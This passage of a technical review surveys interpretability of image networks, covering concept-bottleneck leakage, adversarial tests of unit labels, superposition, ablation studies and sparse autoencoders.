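Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a score for "young" that carries the name of a basketball team, which helps the network predict "male". Checking how accurately the network predicts "young" might not reveal this.

Recent studies therefore measure leakage directly, often with mutual information, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another. If $\hat{C}$ is a concept's score, $C$ its true value and $Y$ the answer, a concept leaks information about the task when

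$$I(\hat{C}; Y) > I(C; Y).$$

A low score on such measures is a good sign only if the network also uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average excess of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. A third design scored only 0.002 because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer from the image. These figures come from one training run per design.

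Many researchers still try to remove the extra information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises it during training and reports that accuracy on birds then rises with every group of concepts a user corrects. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all of it is a mistake, because concept lists are rarely complete and a network restricted to them will be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information is useful for the task and a correction leaves it intact. To encourage benign leakage, he adds a training term that penalises wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values.

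He tested the idea on birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A network with those concepts and 500 free units named 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck with the same concepts. The two predicted the concepts about equally well (AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%). Corrections worked better in the leaky network.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. The two networks shared 4.3 of them on average, nearly as many as two training runs of the independent bottleneck shared (4.5). He takes this to suggest that the leaky network uses concepts in much the same way. But a unit's weight alone doesn't determine how much it contributes, as the bird example of Bae and colleagues showed for class activation maps, and 500 free units with small weights can together contribute more than five concepts. The leaky network gains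 about 26 points from information outside the 22 concepts, and a user who sees only the concepts can't tell which answers depend on that information. His case is therefore strong for accuracy and corrections but weaker for explanations.

In one experiment that also bears on Dong's approach, he trained an otherwise ordinary network while setting 22 of its units to the true values of the concepts, but never trained it to predict those concepts. The units still came to match the concepts, with an average AUC of 80.8%. Setting a unit to a concept's value during training ties the concept to that particular unit, which Dong's interpretive loss does not do.

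### Fewer annotations and larger networks

Concept bottlenecks originally needed people to label every concept in every training image. Dong's group had avoided this labelling by using existing captions. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, use no concept labels. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a network's activations as a few active features out of many, and use an ordinary classifier as a teacher. In each round, the method finds images on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's and adds the feature that best explains the difference.

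People or programs name the features only at the end, when a few dozen remain instead of thousands. Stammer and colleagues report that their bottlenecks stay close to the teacher's accuracy while using fewer concepts than other annotation-free methods. They still recommend that a person check the names, partly because a correctly named feature may reflect a coincidence in the data.

The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to a language model with eight billion parameters. According to its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the model splits its internal state into about 33,000 concepts with labels from training, about 100,000 learned without labels, and a remainder. The last step is linear, so each output is an exact sum of contributions, as a class score is in a network with global average pooling.

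Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token (a word or part of a word) comes from concepts, and that the model detects its known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%. These are the company's own figures, and the 84% includes both labelled concepts and those the model found by itself. The high AUC doesn't rule out leakage, since Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky and independent networks had almost the same AUC.

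## Testing unit labels with adversarial images: a second study by Dong et al. (2017)

Researchers usually name a unit from ordinary photographs, so the name may not hold for other images. A severe test is to use adversarial images, which are photographs altered so slightly that people see no change but a network misclassifies them. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) examined what units respond to when a network makes such a mistake. They concluded that units respond to objects only as "recurrent discriminative patches", pieces of image that occur often and help to tell classes apart, and do not truly detect the objects. If they are right, a name such as "bird head" is mistaken even when people readily accept it.

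### Half a million altered photographs

Dong and colleagues made ten altered copies of each of the 50,000 validation images from the ImageNet contest, aiming each copy at a different wrong class chosen from those with the lowest probability for that image. The group designed the copies to mislead AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together, so that they would not depend on a quirk of one network. All three networks classified fewer than 0.4% of the copies correctly.

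Ordinary mistakes, such as confusing a tabby with a tiger cat, would have been less informative because they are small and understandable. Calling a tabby a school bus is a larger error, and it has two possible explanations. The units may still respond to the right objects while the later layers produce the wrong label from those responses, or the units themselves may respond to the wrong things.

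To find out, the group compared the 500 real images and the 5,000 altered images that activated each unit most, which were the top 1% of each set. Unit 147 in the pool5 layer of VGG-16 looked like a bird-head detector on the real images. Its top altered images showed various other objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. Altered images of birds did not activate it. Dong and colleagues found similar cases in AlexNet and ResNet-18 and took these results as support for the second explanation.

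The design of the experiment partly guarantees this pattern. VGG-16 computes its class scores from pool5, so an alteration that makes the network classify a bus as a bird has to change some pool5 units, most likely those that normally help to identify birds. Sorting the altered images by activation then puts these cases at the top. A more direct test would have compared unit 147's activation on the same bird photograph before and after the alteration, and after adding random noise of the same size instead.

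### Scoring how specific a unit is

To go beyond examples, the group needed a score for how closely a unit keeps to one kind of thing. For each unit, let $p_j$ be the share of its 500 top real images that belong to class $j$. A simple count of classes would treat a unit that responds to several breeds of dog like one that responds to dogs, cars and cakes. The group therefore used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. If $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between two classes in the tree, their similarity is

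$$C_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 1,$$

and the unit's score for the level and consistency of its concept is

$$\text{LC} = p^\top C\, p = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, C_{ij}\, p_j .$$

A unit that responded to a single class would score 1. A unit split evenly between two classes would score $0.5 + 0.5\,C_{12}$, which is 0.57 for classes at distance 2, such as two kinds of cat, and 0.50 for classes at distance 4, such as a Persian cat and a wolfhound. Similarity falls so steeply with distance that classes four steps apart count as almost unrelated.

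Real scores are much lower because the contest has only 50 validation images per class, so the top 500 must come from at least ten classes. Even if ten classes were all at distance 2 from each other, the score would be only about 0.22. One of the group's examples, a unit for birds, scored 0.17, close to this limit, while a unit for yellow objects scored 0.05.

Five volunteers each compared 2,000 pairs of VGG-16 units, with nine highlighted top images per unit, and chose the unit that more consistently represented a higher-level concept. The score agreed with their choices in 83.65% to 88.6% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing, so it is a fair summary of what people see in the top images. But it measures how narrow a unit's range of classes is, not whether the unit detects an object. A perfect wheel detector would score poorly because wheels occur on cars, bicycles and tractors.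 A unit that responded to the branches behind birds could score well.

### What the altered images showed and what the networks called them

Every altered image has an original class, which people still see, and a target class, which the network gives it. Let $q$ be the distribution of original classes among a unit's top altered images, and $\tilde q$ the distribution of their target classes. Dong and colleagues compared each with the distribution for real images, $p$, by cosine similarity:

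$$\text{CS}_1 = \frac{p^\top C\, q}{\sqrt{p^\top C\, p}\,\sqrt{q^\top C\, q}}, \qquad \text{CS}_2 = \frac{p^\top C\, \tilde q}{\sqrt{p^\top C\, p}\,\sqrt{\tilde q^\top C\, \tilde q}} .$$

CS1 is high if the unit responds to the same visible content in real and altered images, and CS2 is high if its response instead matches the network's prediction. Suppose the real images that activate a unit most all show birds. If the altered images that activate it most are all buses that the network classifies as birds, CS1 is about 0 and CS2 is about 1. If they are all birds that the network classifies as something else, CS1 is about 1 and CS2 is about 0.

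The two can't both be close to 1 for such a unit, because no altered image has the same original and target class. But both can be moderately high. If half the images were buses classified as birds and half were birds classified as buses, each score would be 0.71. A unit that responds to yellow things of every kind could even score high on both, since its images come from many classes whether they are grouped by original or target class. The comparison is therefore most informative for units with high LC scores.

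In all three networks, units with higher LC scores had lower CS1 and higher CS2. So the units that looked most like object detectors followed the wrong answer most closely. Unit 147 is therefore not an isolated case, but the earlier objection still applies. Units that respond to a narrow range of classes are probably the most useful for producing a particular class, so an alteration aimed at that class is likely to activate them.

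### Training units to resist the alterations

The group then tried to make the units respond to what an image shows. Their training uses each image $x$ together with an altered copy $x^*$, and minimises

$$L = \alpha\,\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f(x^*), y\big) + \beta\,\big\|\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $f$ the network's prediction, $\ell$ the classification error and $\phi$ the activations of the last convolutional layer. The first two terms reward the network for classifying both images correctly. Training on altered images in this way is called adversarial training. The third term, the consistent loss, penalises any difference between the activations for the two images. Without it, a network could give both images the right class while its units responded differently to them. The group set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.1.

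Dong et al. used two ratios to measure the effect on whole layers. The first, $r_1$, is the average distance from an altered image's activations to those of real images of its original class, divided by the average distance among those real images. A value of 1 means the altered image is a typical member of its original class. The second, $r_2$, is the average distance from the altered image's activations to those of real images of the target class, divided by the average distance between the two classes. A value below 1 means the alteration has moved the image towards the target class.

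| Network | $r_1$ before | $r_1$ after | $r_2$ before | $r_2$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Before the new training, an altered image in ResNet-18 was 34% further from its original class than a typical member. Afterwards it was about as close as a typical member, although it still leaned towards the target class, as measured by $r_2$. CS1 stayed high and CS2 low for units with high LC scores, and the top real and altered images showed similar things.

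However, the group appears to have run these tests on the half-million images made against the old networks. The retrained networks classified 41% to 46% of those images correctly, so many of the alterations no longer worked, and unsurprisingly the units resisted them too. New alterations made against each retrained network are a fairer test. When each pixel could change by one level on the scale from 0 to 255, accuracy was 21% for AlexNet, 48% for VGG-16 and 21% for ResNet-18. With changes of five levels, it fell to 4%, 10% and 4%. These figures are better than those of the original networks, but they don't support the conclusion that the units now respond to true objects whatever the alteration. The group also didn't compare its method with adversarial training without the consistent loss, so the contribution of the third term is unknown.

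### Tracing a prediction back to units

Dong and colleagues wanted reliable labels so that users could see which units contributed to a prediction. They adapted the prediction difference from their captioning study, which sets one unit to zero and measures the change in an output. Here the output is the full list of class probabilities. If $v$ is the change in that list when unit $i$ is removed, the unit's influence is $v^\top C\, v$, where the matrix $C$ accounts for similarity between classes. If the removal shifts a probability of 0.5 from "moving van" to an unrelated class, the influence is 0.5. If the two classes are at distance 2, it is 0.43, so a shift between similar classes counts for somewhat less.

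In one example, a VGG-16 network classified an altered photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, as a moving van. One of the most influential units was labelled "bird", which doesn't fit a van, so a user could suspect that something was wrong with the image. However, the influence score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a unit supported or opposed the prediction. The bird unit may have mattered because removing it would have made "van" even more likely. The paper gives a few such examples but doesn't test whether people can spot altered images this way.

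Dong et al. used a statistical check to detect altered images without unit labels. They modelled the typical activations for each class and flagged images whose activations did not fit the class the network assigned. The check separated real from altered images with an AUC of 0.817 for AlexNet, 0.847 for VGG-16 and 0.926 for ResNet-18. The alterations were not designed to evade the check, so it might do worse against someone who knew about it.

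### From "no detection" to "ambiguity"

Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) published a short version of the study under the same title, with a more cautious claim. They write that a unit "admittedly detects a semantic meaningful concept" in real images, but call the unit ambiguous if images without the concept can also activate it. They made new altered images for each network, including the retrained ones, which removes the main weakness of the earlier test.

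Dong et al. also ran Network Dissection on real and altered images from Broden, the method's collection of annotated images. The table gives the percentage of units in each network that matched an object or a texture.

| Network | Objects, real | Objects, altered | Textures, real | Textures, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 12.1 |
| AlexNet, retrained | 16.4 | 11.3 | 20.7 | 18.8 |
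| VGG-16 | 34.6 | 6.4 | 11.9 | 2.9 |
| VGG-16, retrained | 30.9 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8 | 6.1 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-18, retrained | 33.8 | 6.8 | 21.3 | 15.0 |

On altered images, the share of object units in the ordinary VGG-16 fell from 34.6% to 6.4%, while the retrained VGG-16 still had 17.4%. In ResNet-18, retraining raised the share of object units on altered images only from 6.1% to 6.8%. Across all six kinds of concept, ResNet-18's share of matching units on these images rose by 14.5 percentage points, of which textures accounted for 10.7. The training therefore made ResNet-18's labels more stable mainly by adding texture units that withstand the alterations, rather than the reliable object detectors originally hoped for.

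The ordinary VGG-16 and ResNet-18 also lost most of their texture units, which does not fit well with the idea that only units tied to particular classes are fooled. The figures count units that match any concept, including a unit that changed from "bird" to "car", so the proportion of units that kept the same label may be lower than the figures suggest.

On real images, the networks lost 1.4 to 3.9 points of top-5 accuracy in the 2017 version and 5.6 to 12.3 points of top-1 accuracy in the 2019 version. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since the top-1 losses in 2017 were 2.1 to 5.4 points. The loss for VGG-16 was almost the same both times, but the loss for ResNet-18 rose from 2.1 to 12.3 points, a large loss for so little gain in object units.

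### Does a fooled unit detect anything?

A unit can detect bird heads in ordinary photographs and still fail on images designed to defeat it. The reasoning in Dong et al. (2017) would also apply to the network as a whole. VGG-16 classified 68.2% of the real images correctly but only 0.32% of the altered ones, which by that reasoning would mean that it never recognised birds and that its output for "bird" responds only to patches. Few people would accept this, because the network does tell birds from other things in photographs it has never seen.

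Random noise helps to separate the two readings. If a unit's label were an accident of a few photographs, almost any disturbance should change it. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added noise to the images from which Network Dissection derives its labels. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG-16, faint noise (a standard deviation of 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) changed between 1% and 13% of the labels, depending on the type of noise. Designed alterations of at most 0.016 per pixel, made to fewer than 10% of the images, changed 96% of the labels tested in that layer. Most labels survive faint random changes but not deliberate ones, which suggests that the units' detection is fragile. Stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, changed between 18% and 42% of the labels, so they are not especially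 robust to random changes either.

Labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials were easier to change deliberately than those for textures and colours. The paper's headline figure, that faint noise changes up to 28% of labels, is for MILAN, a program that describes units in free text. The same noise changed about 6% of Network Dissection's labels.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A defender of the 2017 claim could reply that a unit which responds to something invisible in a bus is not a bird-head detector, however well it does on ordinary photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give this reply some force. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, and consider two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it agrees with the class on average, and robust if this remains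 true after the worst alteration $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 \quad \text{(robust)}.$$

Suppose two features have averages of 1 and 0.5. If an alteration can lower the first by at most 0.2, its average stays positive, at 0.8 or more. If it can lower the second by 2, that average can fall to −1.5, so the second feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will use both features.

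To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, so that a network misclassified every image according to a fixed rule, such as dogs as cats. They then gave each image the wrong class as its label. To a person, the new training set looks full of mistakes. Yet a new network trained on it classified 43.7% of the original, unaltered test images correctly, against 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. Learning from the visible content would have led it to the wrong answers, so it must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations added. When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%.

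These results suggest a better account of unit 147, which may respond both to bird heads and to faint patterns that accompany them in ordinary photographs. An alteration could then add the patterns without the head. If so, "bird head" would correctly describe when the unit is active in real photographs, but only partly describe what activates it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. However, their experiments concern whole networks and do not measure how much any labelled unit depends on such patterns.

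*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In that case the unit would detect part of the object, but too little of it to be reliable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are useful in a broader sense, arguing that truly useful features should also allow a network to learn good general representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates altered images that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Dong and colleagues' half-million images fooled three networks at once, so blind spots in a single network are unlikely to explain them.

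### Overlapping features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a mechanism that doesn't require special patterns in the photographs. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so the features have to overlap. The overlaps normally do little harm because few features are active at once. But if 50 features each overlap the bird feature by 0.1, an alteration that activates each of them by 0.1 raises the bird feature by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, even with nothing bird-like in the image. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also traces adversarial images to such overlaps.

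Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. More superposition generally made these networks easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced superposition, about halving the overlaps between features. Nobody can measure or adjust superposition directly in real networks, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s instead. The activations of more robust networks were easier to reconstruct from a few features. This is consistent with less superposition, but it is indirect evidence.

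The evidence on object labels goes against Dong and colleagues' hope that robust training would make single units easier to label, as it should if overlaps are the cause. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, applied Network Dissection to adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Many units had changed from detecting objects to detecting textures and colours, and a narrower range of images activated each unit strongly. These simpler units may be easier to describe, but fewer had the object labels that made Network Dissection interesting. Dong and colleagues' table shows a similar increase in texture units.

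The networks as a whole moved in the opposite direction, towards shape. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, the robust networks chose the shape in 67% of the answers that matched either one, and the ordinary networks in 25%. A network can therefore rely on shape even when most of its labelled units detect textures and colours, so judging it by its unit labels alone would be misleading. Robustness also reduced top-1 accuracy on real images by 17 to 26 percentage points.

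### How far a label can be trusted

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) give formal guarantees for unit labels, but only on ordinary images. They treat the images used for naming as a random sample and calculate how far the measured match between a unit and a concept can be from the true one. The possible error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so four times as many images halve it. The error also depends on the measure used to score the match. In their simulations with a rare concept, IoU and precision had much smaller errors than AUC and recall.

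They also propose naming each unit 100 times, each time on a random resample of the images, and reporting enough labels to cover at least 95 of the runs. A unit with one label in its set is more trustworthy than a unit with six. But the guarantees assume that the images come from the same source as the ones the label will be applied to, so they don't cover deliberately altered images. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in language models, where tiny changes to a text can alter which labelled features are active while barely affecting the model's own activations.

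This fragility may matter little to someone studying a network on ordinary photographs, but it matters more when another party has a reason to mislead. Srivastava and colleagues describe an auditor who uses test images supplied by the developer to check whether a network has units for skin colour. The developer could alter the images invisibly so that those units get harmless labels. Auditors could prevent this by using their own images, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that auditors can't collect a new set for every task.

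## Removing and combining units: whether a single unit is the right thing to label

A unit may respond to beds in thousands of photographs and still have no effect on whether the network classifies a photograph as a bedroom. The usual test is to switch the unit off, which is called ablation, and measure how much worse the network performs. In an early study, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that units closely tied to one class were no more important to the network's performance than other units, and warned that studying such units might be misleading.

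### Overall accuracy and the accuracy of one class

Morcos and colleagues worked with a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each unit they found the class with the highest average activation, $\mu_{\max}$, and the average over all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$. The unit's class selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

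which is 0 for a unit that is equally active for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one. They then set the unit to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images grew.

More selective units were not clearly more important in either the digit network or the CIFAR-10 network. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, but nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. There was no relationship in the later layers, which contain most labelled object detectors.

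Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, did a similar experiment but measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes, one unit in the fifth layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. No single unit's removal changed overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half of the fifth-layer units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

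The two results are compatible. Suppose a network has 100 equally common classes and classifies 60% of the images in each correctly. Unit A detects beds, and removing it lowers accuracy on "bedroom" from 60% to 10% without affecting the other 99 classes. Overall accuracy then falls by 50/100 = 0.5 points, to 59.5%. Unit B responds a little to everything, and removing it lowers accuracy on every class by one point, so overall accuracy falls to 59%. Removing B therefore does twice as much damage to overall accuracy, although only removing A makes a class collapse. If each selective unit matters for only a few classes, one would expect a weak or negative correlation between selectivity and overall damage. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that other classes often improve when a selective unit is removed, which can offset the loss and leave overall accuracy unchanged.

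The largest of 365 losses will often look dramatic, so it should be compared with the effect of removing random units. When Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, always choosing the one whose removal hurt a given class most, the class lost 28 points on average after five units and more than 40 after ten. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

They also tested whether a unit's concepts predict which class is harmed most by removing it. They trained a simple classifier on the Network Dissection overlap scores of units in three AlexNets and applied it to units in two others. It predicted the correct class, out of 365, for 38.7% of units. Concept scores therefore contain information about what a unit contributes, although class selectivity was almost as accurate a predictor (38.1%).

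### Twenty units for a ski resort

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) asked how much a network's ability to recognise one class depends on a handful of units. They used a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scene classes, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. For each class, they used training images to rank the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on that class. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on other images. Accuracy for a single class is how well the network tells its images from those of all other classes, with chance at 50%.

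| Units left in the layer | "Ski resort" against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

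This is strong evidence that a class depends on few units, but weaker evidence for the labels, because the group chose the units by their effect and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow and trees easily seem fitting once one knows that the class is "ski resort". The group tested labels more directly in experiments on a network that generates pictures. Removing 20 "tree" units from a generator of church scenes eliminated more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact, so the effect matched the labels. Switching on "door" units added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky.

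More generally, ablation can show that a network relies on its bed unit, but recognising bedrooms may not require one. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that a network trained with a unit may fail without it, even if a network could have learned to do without such a unit from the start. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised class selectivity during training, and in a follow-up study they found that less selective networks were more robust to natural corruptions of the images. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), a network that had lost about 80% of the filters in its most important layers could recover to within four points of its former accuracy.

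### Weighing all the units at once

Even a unit that matters may be only part of how a network represents a concept. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared the best single unit for each concept with a weighted combination of all units in the layer. They used annotated images from Broden and mainly an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

For outlining a concept, they started from the same masks as Network Dissection. Let $b_k$ be 1 at positions where unit $k$ is among its strongest 0.5% of activations and 0 elsewhere. Training finds one weight per unit, $w_k$, and marks a position as the concept where

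$$\sum_k w_k\, b_k > 0 .$$

For "dog", a unit for dog faces might get a weight of 1, a unit for fur 0.8 and a unit for cat faces −2. A position where only the fur unit is active counts as dog. If the cat-face unit is active there too, the sum is −1.2 and the position does not count. Using a single unit is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. To decide whether an image contains the concept at all, the method averages each feature map and learns a weight for each average.

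Combinations of units outlined concepts with two to four times the IoU of the best single unit in networks trained with labels, and five to six times in networks trained without them. Performance peaked at about eight units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. A single unit could also serve several concepts. For example, one responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

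The factors probably exaggerate the gap between single units and combinations. As in Network Dissection, the small fixed mask keeps a single unit's IoU low. Together, 16 units can cover up to 16 times as many pixels, so some of the gain must come from larger masks. Fong and Vedaldi also scored outlines only on images that contain the concept, so a combination that marked every animal could score well on "dog".

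Testing whether an image contains the concept avoids both problems because it uses average activations and includes images without the concept. In this test, the combination of units in AlexNet's fifth layer equalled or beat the best single unit for 88.1% of concepts. For outlining concepts, the figure was 75.7%, and the exceptions were mostly small objects or concepts with few training images. The conclusion that most concepts involve several units therefore holds, even if the exact factor is doubtful.

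### Labels with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, still labelled single units but let each label be a logical formula combining Broden's concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their program looks for the formula whose mask best overlaps with the unit's mask.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, "water" covers 5,000 and they share 600. The IoU is 600/5,400 = 0.11. If 3,000 of the water pixels are blue and only 50 of those lie in the mask, then "water AND NOT blue" covers 2,000 pixels and shares 550 with the mask. The IoU rises to 550/2,450 = 0.22 because the formula excludes a large area where the unit is rarely active.

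Trying every formula would take too long, so the program keeps the ten best formulas at each step and extends each by one more concept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that this kind of search can miss the best formula.

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained ResNet-18. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable, because the longer search also includes the shorter formulas. The formulas themselves are more informative than the increase. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", but the unit's longer formula includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields and excludes football fields, so the unit detects sports grounds in general.

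The two researchers inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. Which group a unit is put in depends partly on the viewer. Someone could read the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a random list if they didn't notice that all three have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

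### Directions that matter to a prediction

A combination that detects a concept well may still have no influence on the network's answer. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) choose combinations of units by their contribution to a class score, without using a list of concepts.

Their method inserts a rotation into the network and immediately undoes it, which leaves every score unchanged but gives access to the rotated activations. It then divides these into groups, called subspaces. Write $\mathbf{a}$ for the units' activations at one position, $\mathbf{c}$ for how strongly the class score responds to each unit, and $U_k$ for the matrix that picks out subspace $k$. The contribution of the subspace is

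$$R_k = (U_k^\top \mathbf{a})^\top (U_k^\top \mathbf{c}),$$

and the contributions of all subspaces add up to that of the whole layer. For example, let two units have activations (3, 1) and responses (1, 1). They contribute 3 and 1, so neither accounts for the whole score of 4. The mixed direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ has an activation of $4/\sqrt{2}$ and a response of $2/\sqrt{2}$, and contributes all 4. The direction at right angles to it contributes nothing.

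One version of the method finds the single most relevant direction. Another divides a layer into several subspaces, each contributing strongly on some images, and draws a heat map for each. For "basketball", the heat maps for four subspaces of a VGG-16 highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball, which an ordinary heat map would merge.

The group tested the maps on 50 ImageNet classes by removing each map's highest-ranked patches and tracking the class score. The table gives results for four subspaces in one VGG-16, where a lower number means the score fell faster. The columns use two ways of tracing a score back to the image, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Shapley values, which average a part's effect over many combinations of the other parts.

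| How the layer is divided | With LRP | With Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 5.97 | 5.54 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 2.96 |
| Units grouped by Network Dissection label | 3.36 | 3.30 |
| Relevant subspaces | 2.81 | 2.52 |

Relevant subspaces did best in both columns. With Shapley values, even random subspaces did somewhat better than grouping units by their labels, though the difference is close to the margin of error. A single mixed direction also did better than the single most relevant unit (5.36 against 7.67 with LRP).

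These results count against using unit labels to explain predictions, but the comparison was uneven. Chormai and colleagues fitted their subspaces to each class using the network's own responses, while Network Dissection's labels apply to every class. The subspaces also have no names, so a person has to look at the heat maps and decide that one of them shows "outfits".

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

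The leading explanation for why a unit responds to unrelated things is superposition, the overlap of features that Gorton and Lewis used to explain adversarial images.

Two units can represent three features if parrots produce the activations (1, 0), phones (0, 1) and rulers (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to parrots and rulers and the second to phones and rulers, so no single concept describes either unit. The two activations together still identify the object if only one object is present. But a parrot next to a phone gives (1, 1), which looks like a strong response to a ruler. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

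A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. An encoder turns a layer's activations $\mathbf{v}$ into a longer list of features $\mathbf{z}$, none of them negative, and a decoder rebuilds the activations as $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, a weighted sum of one direction per feature. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{v} - \hat{\mathbf{v}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k .$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second penalizes active features. In the example, the decoder could rebuild (0.7, 0.7) from 0.7 of "parrot" and 0.7 of "phone", with a penalty of 1.4λ, or from "ruler" alone, with a penalty of λ. Training favours "ruler" because its penalty is smaller.

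Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, applied this to CLIP's image encoder. Their Monosemanticity Score measures whether a feature responds to only one concept. It is the average similarity of all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature. They computed similarity with a separate network, DINOv2. Suppose two parrot photographs with a similarity of 0.9 both activate a feature fully, and a ruler with a similarity of 0.1 to each activates it at a tenth of that strength. The score is (0.9 + 0.01 + 0.01)/1.2 = 0.77. If the ruler activated the feature fully, the score would be 0.37.

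In 1,000 comparisons of two sets of images, people chose the set with the higher score as more focused 79.0% of the time. They agreed with the score 93.5% of the time when the two scores differed greatly and 55.7% of the time when they were close.

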